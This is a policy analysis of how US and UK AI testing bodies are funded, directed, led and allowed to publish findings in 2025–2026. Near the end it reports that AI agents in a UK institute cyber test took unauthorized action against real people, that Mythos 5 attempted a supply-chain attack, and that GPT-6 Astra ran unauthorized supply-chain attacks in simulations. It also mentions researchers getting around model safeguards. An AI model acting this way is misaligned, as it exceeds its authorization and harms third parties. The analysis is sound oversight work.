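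A delay hurts a testing body more when the developer has already set a launch date. If a developer gives the center two weeks with an unreleased model, a one-week lapse would take up half that time, and a 43-day lapse like the one in 2025 would span three such periods. At its past pace of about two evaluations a month, the center would miss about three during the longer lapse.

The center could test the models after launch instead. By then the public would be using them, and the developer would have lost the chance to fix faults before release. A developer could also delay a launch until the testers came back, but the agreements are voluntary and competitors might not wait.

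A lapse in US government funding could also delay testing in the UK. In September, the White House asked developers to withhold models from the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them. If it repeated that request and a lapse then closed those agencies, the UK institute would have to wait for Congress to restore their funding before it could test the models.

### Why British agencies stay open

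Britain also begins its financial year before Parliament has approved the full budget. The year starts in April, and the House of Commons normally approves the main estimates in July. To cover the gap, Parliament approves interim money in advance through a Vote on Account. Each department usually gets 45 percent of its spending for the year before. Four months of spending takes only about a third of a year's money, so departments have some to spare. If one still runs short, the Treasury can lend it money from a reserve called the Contingencies Fund before Parliament approves the spending.

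The UK institute's budget line for 2025–26 was £69 million, and 45 percent of that, about £31 million, would cover just over six months of the £60 million planned for 2026–27. This is only a guide, because Parliament votes the interim money to whole departments and ministers divide it.

A British government that could not get its spending through the Commons would be expected to resign or call an election. Departments would keep running on interim funding while politicians settled who would govern.

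## Changing the mandate and replacing the director

A government can redirect a testing body without waiting for a budget. Since 2023, presidents and commerce secretaries have rewritten the US center's tasks, assigned part of its subject area to other agencies and replaced its director, all without a new law. British ministers changed the UK institute's remit with an announcement.

A new mandate usually comes with a strong statement of purpose, which can make the change look larger or smaller than it is. Comparing the old and new texts is a more reliable way to see which risks, duties and audiences were added or removed. The institute's tests also need checking, because a duty removed from the text may never have been carried out.

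### The US center's tasks in 2023 and 2025

The center's first tasks, announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, and to support the work President Biden had just assigned to the department in executive order 14110. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also lists reducing algorithmic discrimination, protecting privacy and authenticating AI-generated content. The center's strategy of May 2024 covered risks to "national security, public safety, and individual rights", according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

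Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced these tasks in June 2025.

| Subject | Founding texts, 2023 | Task list, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Safety and security in general | "Demonstrable" risks to national security |
| Standards | Safety, security and testing | Voluntary standards, mostly for security |
| Authenticating AI-made content | Included | Absent |
| Algorithmic discrimination | Included | Absent |
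| Privacy | Included | Absent |
| Foreign AI systems | Absent | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other countries | Work with similar institutes | Resist "burdensome" regulation of American technology |
| Main outside audience | Researchers and other partners | Industry, as its "primary point of contact" |

The new list still included testing for dangerous capabilities but dropped the subjects closest to civil rights. It added competition with China and a duty to defend American companies against foreign rules. That duty has little to do with measuring risk, and a body that holds it could find it awkward to publish a result that foreign regulators would use against an American company.

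The word "demonstrable" could also narrow the work. Researchers can easily demonstrate that a model helps with a cyberattack, but it is harder to show in advance that a future model might escape its developer's control. The list of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons begins with "such as", so a director could still study other risks, or cite the wording as a reason not to.

Lutnick's explanation, quoted by the U.S. Department of Commerce, was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The statement gives no example of the center censoring or regulating anyone, and the center had no power to do either. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as a continuation of the "core mission under a new name". This fairly describes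 the testing, but not the civil rights duties.

President Trump had revoked executive order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of the new term. For more than four months, the center's mandate therefore referred to an order no longer in force. The center remained part of NIST throughout, as Burkhardt (2025) confirmed in *NIST Announcements* after the June change. A mandate that depends on a president's order can lose its basis in a day, even if the body keeps its staff and offices.

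### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick's announcement. According to the House Science Committee (2026), the White House science office led the drafting and oversees the plan's implementation.

The plan expanded the center's work, recommending that it work with American developers to evaluate their models for national security risks, and study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions. The second task went further than the June list, which included foreign influence but not the political views expressed in a model's answers. The plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI risk framework, the agency's general guidance for organizations that use AI.

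These were recommendations in a policy document and came with no funding. They still helped protect the center, because an official who wanted to close it would have had to explain who would carry out the president's plan.

### Executive order 14409

In June 2026 the president gave an important part of AI testing to other agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed that threshold.

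The same order required those agencies to design a voluntary arrangement for developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The agencies had until August 1 to do both jobs.

The order does not name the US center. The three agencies must consult the commerce secretary, "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology", along with several White House officials. The center's task list did not change and still covered unclassified evaluations of cyber risks, but the NSA was now responsible for the judgment most likely to affect a release. An assessor who compared only the center's successive mandates would miss this change, so assessors also need to read the mandates of neighboring agencies.

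There were reasons to choose the NSA and the Treasury. The NSA has secret knowledge of real systems and of the attacks that work on them, which can be necessary for measuring how well a model attacks those systems. The Treasury oversees the banks, whose exposure to AI-assisted hacking had alarmed officials that spring. The order's focus on cybersecurity also left biological and chemical risks with the center.

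The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not specify which organizations should do the technical work, such as developing the benchmarks. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the software vulnerability clearinghouse it must set up under the order. The three agencies might therefore turn to the center's testers because they have few of their own. That would give the center work and some influence, but another agency would decide what to test and control the results.

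The research service also sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security. The service uses "safety" for matters such as giving a model human values, and "security" for protection against threats such as cyberattacks.

### The third name

The autumn 2026 renaming changed much less. Apart from the new vocabulary, the task list on NIST's page differs from the 2025 version in only one way. The 2025 list twice named the agency's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner in work on standards, while the current list mentions only "NIST staff". This may be simple editing, and NIST may have done it before the renaming, but the laboratory no longer has a stated role in that work.

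NIST also applied the new vocabulary to its other work. It had retitled its general page on artificial intelligence *Super intelligence* by September 30, one day after the president signed the order on terminology. The speed and breadth of the change suggest that the third name had little to do with the center itself.

The renaming of a related group in May 2026 was more significant. NIST's AI Safety Consortium, through which outside organizations contribute to its work, became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST attributed the change to "newly expanded goals" that include innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). The consortium planned six groups on AI measurement and evaluation. FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name* reports that it would keep some of its earlier work while looking for new members. Unlike the center, the consortium can change direction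 by changing its membership, even if it keeps every technical topic.

### What the center tested under each name

The center's published tests changed less than its mandates did. In late 2024, it and the UK institute tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the models launched. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks and software development, but not discrimination or privacy, so most of the duties that Lutnick dropped had produced little public testing. The main exception is content authentication. NIST published a report in November 2024 on ways to label and detect AI-made material, and it lists nothing similar among the center's later publications.

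A topic's absence from the June 2025 list is weak evidence that the center won't work on it. The list doesn't mention privacy, but the center later signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to study data and models without exposing them.

The clearest change was in whose models the center reported on. It began evaluating Chinese models in 2025, starting with DeepSeek's. That first evaluation measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's narratives, which the founding texts had not called for. Part of the shift may have come from Chinese developers releasing strong models, which gave the center more to test, rather than from the mandate.

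The center continued its cyber work, at least at first, after the president signed Executive Order 14409. In the weeks that followed, it tested the safeguards on Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The later name change had no visible effect. NIST's newest draft from the center covers measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves someone's ability to do a task, which is close to what the center was already studying in 2024.

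### Britain's change from safety to security

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the UK institute's new name in Munich on February 14, 2025. When the government founded the institute in November 2023, it promised that the institute would examine everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. Under the 2025 announcement, the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse.

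Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, which was largely true of its testing. Chemical, biological and cyber risks and loss of control over AI had been priorities from the start. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covered all of these, along with political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. The last two are social effects more than security threats in the usual sense, so the institute evidently interpreted its new remit broadly.

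Both governments shifted their institutes' focus from bias toward crime and national security, the UK four months before the US. But the UK institute kept explicit work on loss of control, and ministers did not ask it to defend British companies against foreign regulation. Its researchers could continue most of their work without presenting it as something else.

Ministers did not need a vote to make the change. A later minister could drop loss of control from the mandate in the same way, and whether the institute kept working on it would then depend a great deal on how broadly its leaders read the new text.

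### The US center's directors

The center's closeness to the White House dates back to its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who took the post in February 2024 after working there for President Biden. Officials quoted by the U.S. Department of Commerce praised her as a "key contributor" to the design of Biden's AI order, on which the center's mandate rested.

Kelly left in early February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office, and later joined Anthropic. She gave no public reason for leaving, and there is no public evidence that anyone forced her out. She was closely associated with Biden, so she might have expected to be replaced, or might not have wanted to serve under Trump.

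Collin Burns's departure in April 2026 is more contested. Burns had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Burns started as director on a Monday and was forced out by the White House that Thursday. The newspaper's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about Burns's time at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration over military use of its models.

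The Commerce Department gave a different account. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. In both accounts Burns lost the job within days, but they differ on who made the decision. The department's explanation neither confirms nor rules out the reason reported in the Post.

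Both could be partly right, because a new employee can start work while completing the paperwork, and a department can carry out a decision made in the White House. A worry about conflicts of interest would also have been legitimate, because the director oversees tests of models from Anthropic and its competitors. A government could reasonably require a gap between working for a developer and leading the center. But officials announced no such rule, and Burns's career was easy to check before the offer. If the Post's account of the motive is correct, the White House treated a past employer as a sign of political loyalty.

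Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The Commerce Department's April statement described Fall as the center's "next Director" and did not say that the appointment was temporary. Fall resigned in July after about three months, and a Commerce official then told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. Johnson reported in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department would not explain the circumstances of the departure.

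Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been the center's acting head since then. The Senate had only recently confirmed Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, as director of NIST, which announced the confirmation on July 6 (NIST, 2026). The center's director does not need Senate confirmation, so none of its earlier heads had to go through it. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported in early November that the center still had none.

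The table separates what officials have confirmed or announced from what depends on people whom the reporters did not name.

| Event | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly leaves, February 2025 | Kelly left without giving a reason | |
| Burns loses the post, April 2026 | The department announced Fall as the next director | The White House forced Burns out because of Anthropic |
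| Fall leaves, July 2026 | The department confirmed the resignation | The appointment was always temporary |
| Raman takes over, July 2026 | The department announced an acting role | Raman was already reviewing candidates |
| White House reporting line, autumn 2026 | The White House did not answer questions about the center | Officials there asked the center's staff to report to them informally |

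The documented facts are enough to judge the center's exposure to politics. Four people held or briefly took up its top post in less than 18 months, and no rule required anyone to give a reason for a change. The claim that the White House interfered in Burns's case rests on unnamed sources. It is plausible, because several people gave the Post the same account and the department's vague answer did little to contradict it, but it isn't proved.

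### Leadership of the UK institute

The UK institute has changed leaders too. Its first director was Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, who worked with its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. By November 2026 the directors were de Zoete and Burnikell.

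An interim appointment is a weakness in either country, because an interim director who wants the permanent job has a reason to avoid upsetting the people who will choose the permanent director. Still, no public report describes a minister forcing out a British director, and none of these leaders left within days. The institute also has more continuity below the top, where Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, stayed through the changes of director.

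The director's GCHQ background also suited the institute's new emphasis on security. A new director can change an organization's priorities as surely as a new task list can, and the change attracts less attention when the director is clearly qualified.

### What the center's tests counted for in 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Both use the same underlying model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the US government had explicitly approved Fable's release. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline.

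Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and on June 11 the company's head, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day Lutnick, at the president's direction, told Anthropic that export controls were coming. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

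A phone call between a chief executive and a cabinet member thus had more effect than the center's tests. Transformer describes the center as "only peripherally involved" and attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) similarly presents Lutnick, Bessent and White House officials as the main figures with influence that month, while Fall held technical meetings in Washington.

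The testers mattered more once the government had to decide whether to lift the controls. *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed US official as saying that Anthropic presented a set of fixes that the center and the NSA found inadequate. Anthropic then made further changes, agency heads approved them one by one, and the models returned on July 1. If this account is right, the center's technical judgment helped keep two leading products off the market longer.

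Anthropic gave a different account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that researchers from the center had tested its safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". It also found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws that Fable had identified in Amazon's report. Its new filter blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

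These accounts are hard to reconcile fully, although safeguards can be strong overall and still have one gap that testers want closed. The official had an interest in showing that government pressure improved the product, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that the product had been safe all along. The center could settle the question by publishing its own report, but it stopped publishing its assessments in June.

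OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a gentler version of the same process. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices of the national cyber director and of science and technology policy had asked for a limited launch. OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the company called the arrangement voluntary and said it should not become permanent.

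The center then did more testing, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer its questions. On July 7 a person familiar with the process told Axios that the administration had approved a wide release. A White House official denied that any approval had been necessary. The model launched on July 9.

The best evidence that government testing changed the model comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), he described "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". Altman had good reason to flatter an administration that could delay the next launch. He also credited the government in general, so some of the changes may have come from the NSA or White House officials.

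In the two cases, the center had little influence over whether the government would hold back a model, but considerably more over what the developer had to fix before a release. It also depended on politicians to give it the opportunity to have that influence. Without the export controls, Anthropic could have ignored a bad result.

No published rule connected a test result to a decision. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Fortune that the country had an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules. The executive order of June 2 offers less protection against such a system than the White House suggested. An official said it bars mandatory licensing, but the text only rules out reading its section on frontier models as authorization for a license. The order also leaves export controls in place, and the Commerce Department used them ten days later. Clear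 criteria for holding back a model would help developers and make the center's findings harder for officials to ignore.

### Reporting to the White House

In autumn 2026 the center's staff moved closer to the officials who had made those decisions. Two former officials told the Associated Press about the informal reporting line, and the plan was to put three senior people under Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, who led the two White House offices that had asked OpenAI to limit its release.

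This overlap supports both views of the arrangement. In June the center's results apparently reached the decision-makers late or not at all. Testers who report directly to the decision-makers could correct a mistaken claim before it leads to a ban. But the people receiving the results would also negotiate with the companies. An official who had promised a developer a quick release, or had publicly accused one of recklessness, would have a reason to want a particular result.

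Whether closeness brings independence or influence depends partly on who holds the White House posts, and turnover has been fast. Cairncross lost the cyber job on November 19. *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026) describes conflicting reports on whether he quit or the White House forced him out, and names Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as his replacement. If the plan went ahead, some of the center's senior staff got a new superior within weeks, without any decision about the center.

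Another White House body may want the center's help. On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Duster (2026) reports in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* that the force is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI. When the Associated Press asked about the center, the White House described the force in reply. The administration has also asked developers to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, but it has not said who will check that they do. The White House could informally give that task to the center, which would be an obvious choice, but developers would then have trouble telling whether they were dealing with a measurement agency or the president's staff.

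Little evidence so far supports the hope that being closer to the White House will bring the center money. The president requested a larger center months before the reports of the new reporting line, and the September stopgap made no exception for the center. A White House sponsor could still help in the 2027 budget negotiations, particularly if the budget office had to choose between the center and NIST's other laboratories.

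The White House has apparently already removed one director, which makes the risk to independence easier to see even without an example of an altered finding. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy. A written agreement could serve that aim by leaving methods and conclusions to the center's scientists, while still letting White House officials request tests and receive the results promptly.

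## Controlling which findings are published

Scientists who control their own methods and conclusions may still be unable to publish them. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told the US center to stop releasing its assessments of AI models. The center has released several since then, so it is important to specify which releases stopped.

### Who can stop a report

A developer can often stop a report because the testers need access to its models. Even without a right to block publication, a company that dislikes a report can withhold its next model. Most developers will want to read a report before it appears, because testing an unreleased model can reveal trade secrets and unfixed security flaws. The US government has not disclosed the terms of its testing agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether a company may only remove confidential details or can block a whole report.

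A developer has no such control over models that anyone can download. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own cloud servers, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For comparison, it tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which normally requires the developer's help. Even without political pressure, this difference in control would lead to more public reports on Chinese models than on American ones.

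The center publishes on the website of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, so officials at NIST or the department can also hold back a report or take down a page. As long as Arvind Raman runs both NIST and the center, the center has no separate director to argue with NIST for publication.

The White House has no formal role in releasing NIST's reports, but an informal request to the commerce secretary, who works for the president, may be enough to control whether a report is published.

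Classification rules can keep a report secret. The center's agreements allow testing in classified settings, and a report that uses another agency's secrets needs that agency's clearance. Under executive order 14409, the NSA's director decides when developers and researchers can see results from the new classified tests of cyber capabilities, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). A company might therefore not see the government's results for its own model.

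### The page removed in May

On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Six days later, the link to the announcement led to an error message and then redirected to the center's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why.

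The announcement survives in stored copies. It describes in general terms what the agreements allow and contains no test results or company secrets. Removing it doesn't seem to have ended the testing, since two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that its work on leading models continued. But the page was NIST's public source for the figure of more than 40 completed evaluations, which outsiders need to work out how much the center leaves unpublished. People assessing a testing body can guard against such removals by saving its announcements on the day they appear.

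### The June order and the letters from Congress

On June 9, a week after the president signed the executive order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. The officials included Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director. The center was expected to keep testing models and sharing the results inside government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources.

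Congress created Cairncross's office to coordinate the government's work on cybersecurity, as Frazier explains in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (2026). If the Journal's account is right, an official outside the Commerce Department helped decide what one of the department's units could publish. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, a reply that neither confirmed nor denied the order.

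Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on June 26. He supported the administration's security aims and the NSA's involvement, but asked that the center be allowed to publish "to the extent possible". His argument was mostly about competition with China. Public reports had compared Chinese models with American ones and warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Outside researchers could also build on the reports.

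Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on August 13 (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked Lutnick to justify the removal of the agreement details, the block on assessment reports and the reported dismissal of two directors. He also asked whether the center would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship. His other questions were about the security of Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, and the risks of leaving the center without a permanent director.

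Khanna asked for answers by September 1. A reply from Lutnick would be the best source of an official reason for the halt. The lack of a reply would also be informative, although departments often answer minority-party members late or not at all.

### What the center published before and after June

In November, the summary of the Associated Press article on ABC News said that the center "has stopped publishing its research", but NIST's list of the center's publications shows that this is too broad. The table below covers the center's main technical publications. "Tone" means how the center presented the model.

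| Date | Publication | Developer's country | Subject | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the halt** | | | | |
| November and December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both with the UK institute | US | Tests before launch | Technical |
| September 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | China | Capabilities, security, Chinese government narratives | Critical |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Cyber, software, science, mathematics | Best Chinese model, but behind US leaders |
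| Early 2026 | Two papers on evaluation and monitoring | None | Methods | Neutral |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Capabilities | Comparison with US models |
| **After the halt** | | | | |
| July 17, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | Capabilities, security, safeguards | Best downloadable model, but behind US leaders |
| July 23, 2026 | Kimi K3, with the UK institute | China | Cyber | Well behind US leaders, with weak safeguards |
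| Between late August and mid-October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China | Model assessment | |
| October 2026 | Guidance with two security agencies | None | Incidents during training and testing | Advisory |
| November 24, 2026 | Draft on measuring uplift | None | Methods | Advisory |

The date of the GLM-5.3 assessment is an estimate. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on August 14 and held back the downloadable version for two weeks because of the model's skill at hacking. NIST's summary mentions the downloadable release, and its list places the assessment before the October guidance.

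The list is incomplete. Besides the May announcement, it omits the evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI published on a separate page. A missing entry is therefore weak evidence that someone removed or suppressed a report.

The center has more work under way. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the November draft until February 22, 2027. NIST (2026) also released a draft on attacks against AI systems in November, but it came from the agency's cybersecurity program, so it is little evidence of the center's freedom to publish.

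### What stopped

The center soon resumed publishing assessments of Chinese models after the halt. It released one 38 days after the Journal's report and two more by mid-October. It had released three in the nine months before the halt, so its pace increased.

Officials may have lifted the pause for Chinese models, or it may never have covered them. Budd's letter praised the center's reports on Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared three weeks later, but that timing doesn't show that the letter had any effect.

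The gap in published assessments of American models began long before the reported June order. The last assessment on NIST's list devoted to a new American model is the joint test of OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, about 18 months before the order. The change of administration in January 2025 may help explain the gap, and the companies' own wishes could also have contributed. The order may have blocked reports that the center was preparing, but there was no regular series of public reports on American models for it to end.

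The center still publishes some results for American models as points of comparison. In the GLM-5.2 report, it named Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and gave their scores on nine tests. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets toward turning a known software flaw into a working attack.

| Model | Developer's country | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | US | 57.2 |
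| GPT-5.5 | US | 40.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | US | 38.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 21.4 |

The center presented these scores as evidence that the Chinese model was behind. They also show that the American models were better at developing attacks, which might matter more to a reader worried about hacking. The results in the joint report on Kimi K3 can be read in the same two ways. On average, the Chinese model completed 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the leading American models completed 28.5. Lutnick cited the result on social media as proof of American leadership.

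*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not identify those American models in its written findings. The testers had switched off some of the models' safeguards, so the public versions would be harder to use for an attack. Still, a report on the American models could have used the same figures to assess whether those safeguards were strong enough.

### The missing findings on Chinese propaganda

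The center also appears to have changed what it publishes about censorship and propaganda. Its 2025 report on DeepSeek covered Chinese government narratives, but its GLM-5.2 report has no section on them. Khanna's letter cited press reports that the center had stopped publishing such findings.

The Kimi K3 report is weaker evidence because the testers could run only a few cyber evaluations on the version available to them, so they could not cover every subject.

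The omission is still surprising, because the president's AI Action Plan called for this research. But the plan required the center to publish such evaluations only "as appropriate", so officials could keep the results private and still comply with its wording. The center may instead have dropped the tests to save staff time. The two explanations have different implications for political exposure, and only the department can say which is right.

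### The case for secrecy

The officials who ordered the pause reportedly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A public assessment could help attackers choose a model and show them which safeguards to target. This risk is greatest when a flaw is new and the developer hasn't fixed it. If the model can be downloaded, a fix won't reach copies that people already have.

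The GLM-5.2 report shows that the concern is reasonable, because readers learned from it that a free model never refused to help with ten tasks that involved developing cyberattacks. Publishing too much detail can also ruin a test, because developers may train their models on the questions. The center keeps several of its tests private, including its questions about biology.

A report can leave out dangerous details. The center published how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions, but not the questions themselves. An attacker can also download the model and test it, while a hospital or small company choosing software is less likely to have the skills to do so. The published score therefore probably helps defenders more than attackers.

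Another option is to delay publication. Security researchers commonly report a software flaw to the software's maker and publish the details after a fix. The UK institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have studied how to adapt this practice to AI safeguards. A rule that allowed 90 days for repairs, for example, would protect users without letting officials block publication permanently.

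Keeping a warning inside government may achieve little if CISA, one of the three agencies in charge of the classified process, lacks the people to act on it. The Brennan Center, a legal research organization, points out that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

Public reports also let outsiders check developers' claims. Z.ai had said that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The center found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. American companies make similar claims about their products, but the center has not recently published a report that checks one.

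The center's publications after June make a general security explanation less convincing. In July it released cyberattack scores for Mythos Preview, a model that had worried officials, but left out findings on propaganda, which would be of little use to a hacker. A pause that lasted only until agencies carried out the executive order should also have been short, since their main deadline was August 1.

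Working with intelligence agencies doesn't always prevent publication. The NSA helped write the October guidance, which carries a label allowing anyone to share it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) makes ten recommendations for developers, including notifying the government of incidents and sharing information about them publicly.

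The case for secrecy is strongest for American models before launch, when only a few people may know about a flaw. This justifies delaying a report until the developer has fixed the flaw or released the model, but it doesn't explain why no report appears months later.

### What the UK institute publishes

The AI Security Institute lists about 40 posts between February and late October 2026, more than three times as many as the center lists for the year. The institute also has more than three times the staff, so the number of posts alone doesn't show that it is more willing to publish. The two differ more in what they report about American companies.

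In September, the institute reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models. Such attacks tamper with software or services that the target relies on. In February, the institute described an automated way around the safeguards of the best-defended AI systems. It also publishes detailed results for named products. Digital Today reports that in the institute's evaluation, GPT-5.5 had a 71.4 percent success rate on the hardest set of cyber tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos.

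The institute used to be less open. In early results, apparently from May 2024, it gave the models color names such as Red and Purple, according to the Longterm Wiki. It found that all of them were highly vulnerable to simple attempts to bypass their safeguards, but readers couldn't tell which companies to question. By November 2024 it was naming models in its joint reports with the US center.

Publication can also be slow. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends, appeared in December 2025 after two years of testing. In July 2026 the institute found that downloadable models trailed the leading closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The comparison relied partly on results from internal tests in 2025, and publishing those earlier would have let others follow the trend as it happened. But the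 institute can report on new models quickly, as it did with Mythos Preview after six days.

The institute's most embarrassing disclosure concerned a routine cyber test in 2026, when its AI agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. It published an incident report, then described its security changes and the work that remained. On October 23 it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack during the incident. The institute would probably have disclosed much less if it hid findings that embarrassed it.

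It is harder to judge how the institute would treat an embarrassing finding about British interests. Most of the companies it criticizes are American, so a bad result rarely hurts a British firm, though it could upset a company that ministers want to invest in Britain. Google DeepMind, an American-owned developer based in London, is a better case to examine. The institute expanded its partnership with the company in December 2025, but no title or summary on the institute's list reports a test of a named Google model. Broader reports may include Google's models, and the company's agreement with the institute may limit publication.

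None of the listed summaries criticizes a minister's decision either. The institute may be cautious, or such criticism may fall outside its job of testing AI systems. Its leaders and ministers haven't yet disagreed publicly over a finding, so it's unclear how much freedom the institute has.

### Why joint reports are harder to stop

The two bodies have published three joint assessments of new models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, and Kimi K3 in 2026. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared on both websites on July 23, six weeks after the reported halt in Washington.

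Joint testing offers some protection against suppression because staff in two governments hold the results. If American officials had blocked the Kimi K3 report, the British testers could still have published their own findings, unless the agreement between the two bodies required American consent.

The protection is weaker for American models. The UK institute needs access to them, and the White House interrupted that access in September. If the institute fears losing access again, it may delay a report on request even when no agreement requires it to.

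### Measures of willingness to publish

Delay is the easiest measure to calculate. Kimi K3's assessment came out seven days after the model's release, and GLM-5.2's came out after 31. Part of that time is testing. CAISI (2026) says it completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17, nine days later. Someone was still updating the text during those nine days, because it includes Z.ai's market value as of July 17. Publishing both dates makes it easier to see whether review is delaying reports.

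The share of tests published is more revealing, but calculating it requires a reliable total. By May 5, 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations and published five reports on particular models or groups of models, less than one-eighth of the total. But the announcement gave that total while describing agreements with American developers, so it may include only tests under those agreements. If so, only the two joint reports from 2024 count, and the share is less than 5 percent. An equivalent share can't be calculated from the UK institute's list because it counts posts rather than tests.

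Naming the tested model also matters, because a finding about "a leading model" puts little pressure on any company. Both bodies now name the main model in a report. But the US center did not name the strongest American models in its written findings on Kimi K3, though it had named several in its GLM-5.2 report a week earlier.

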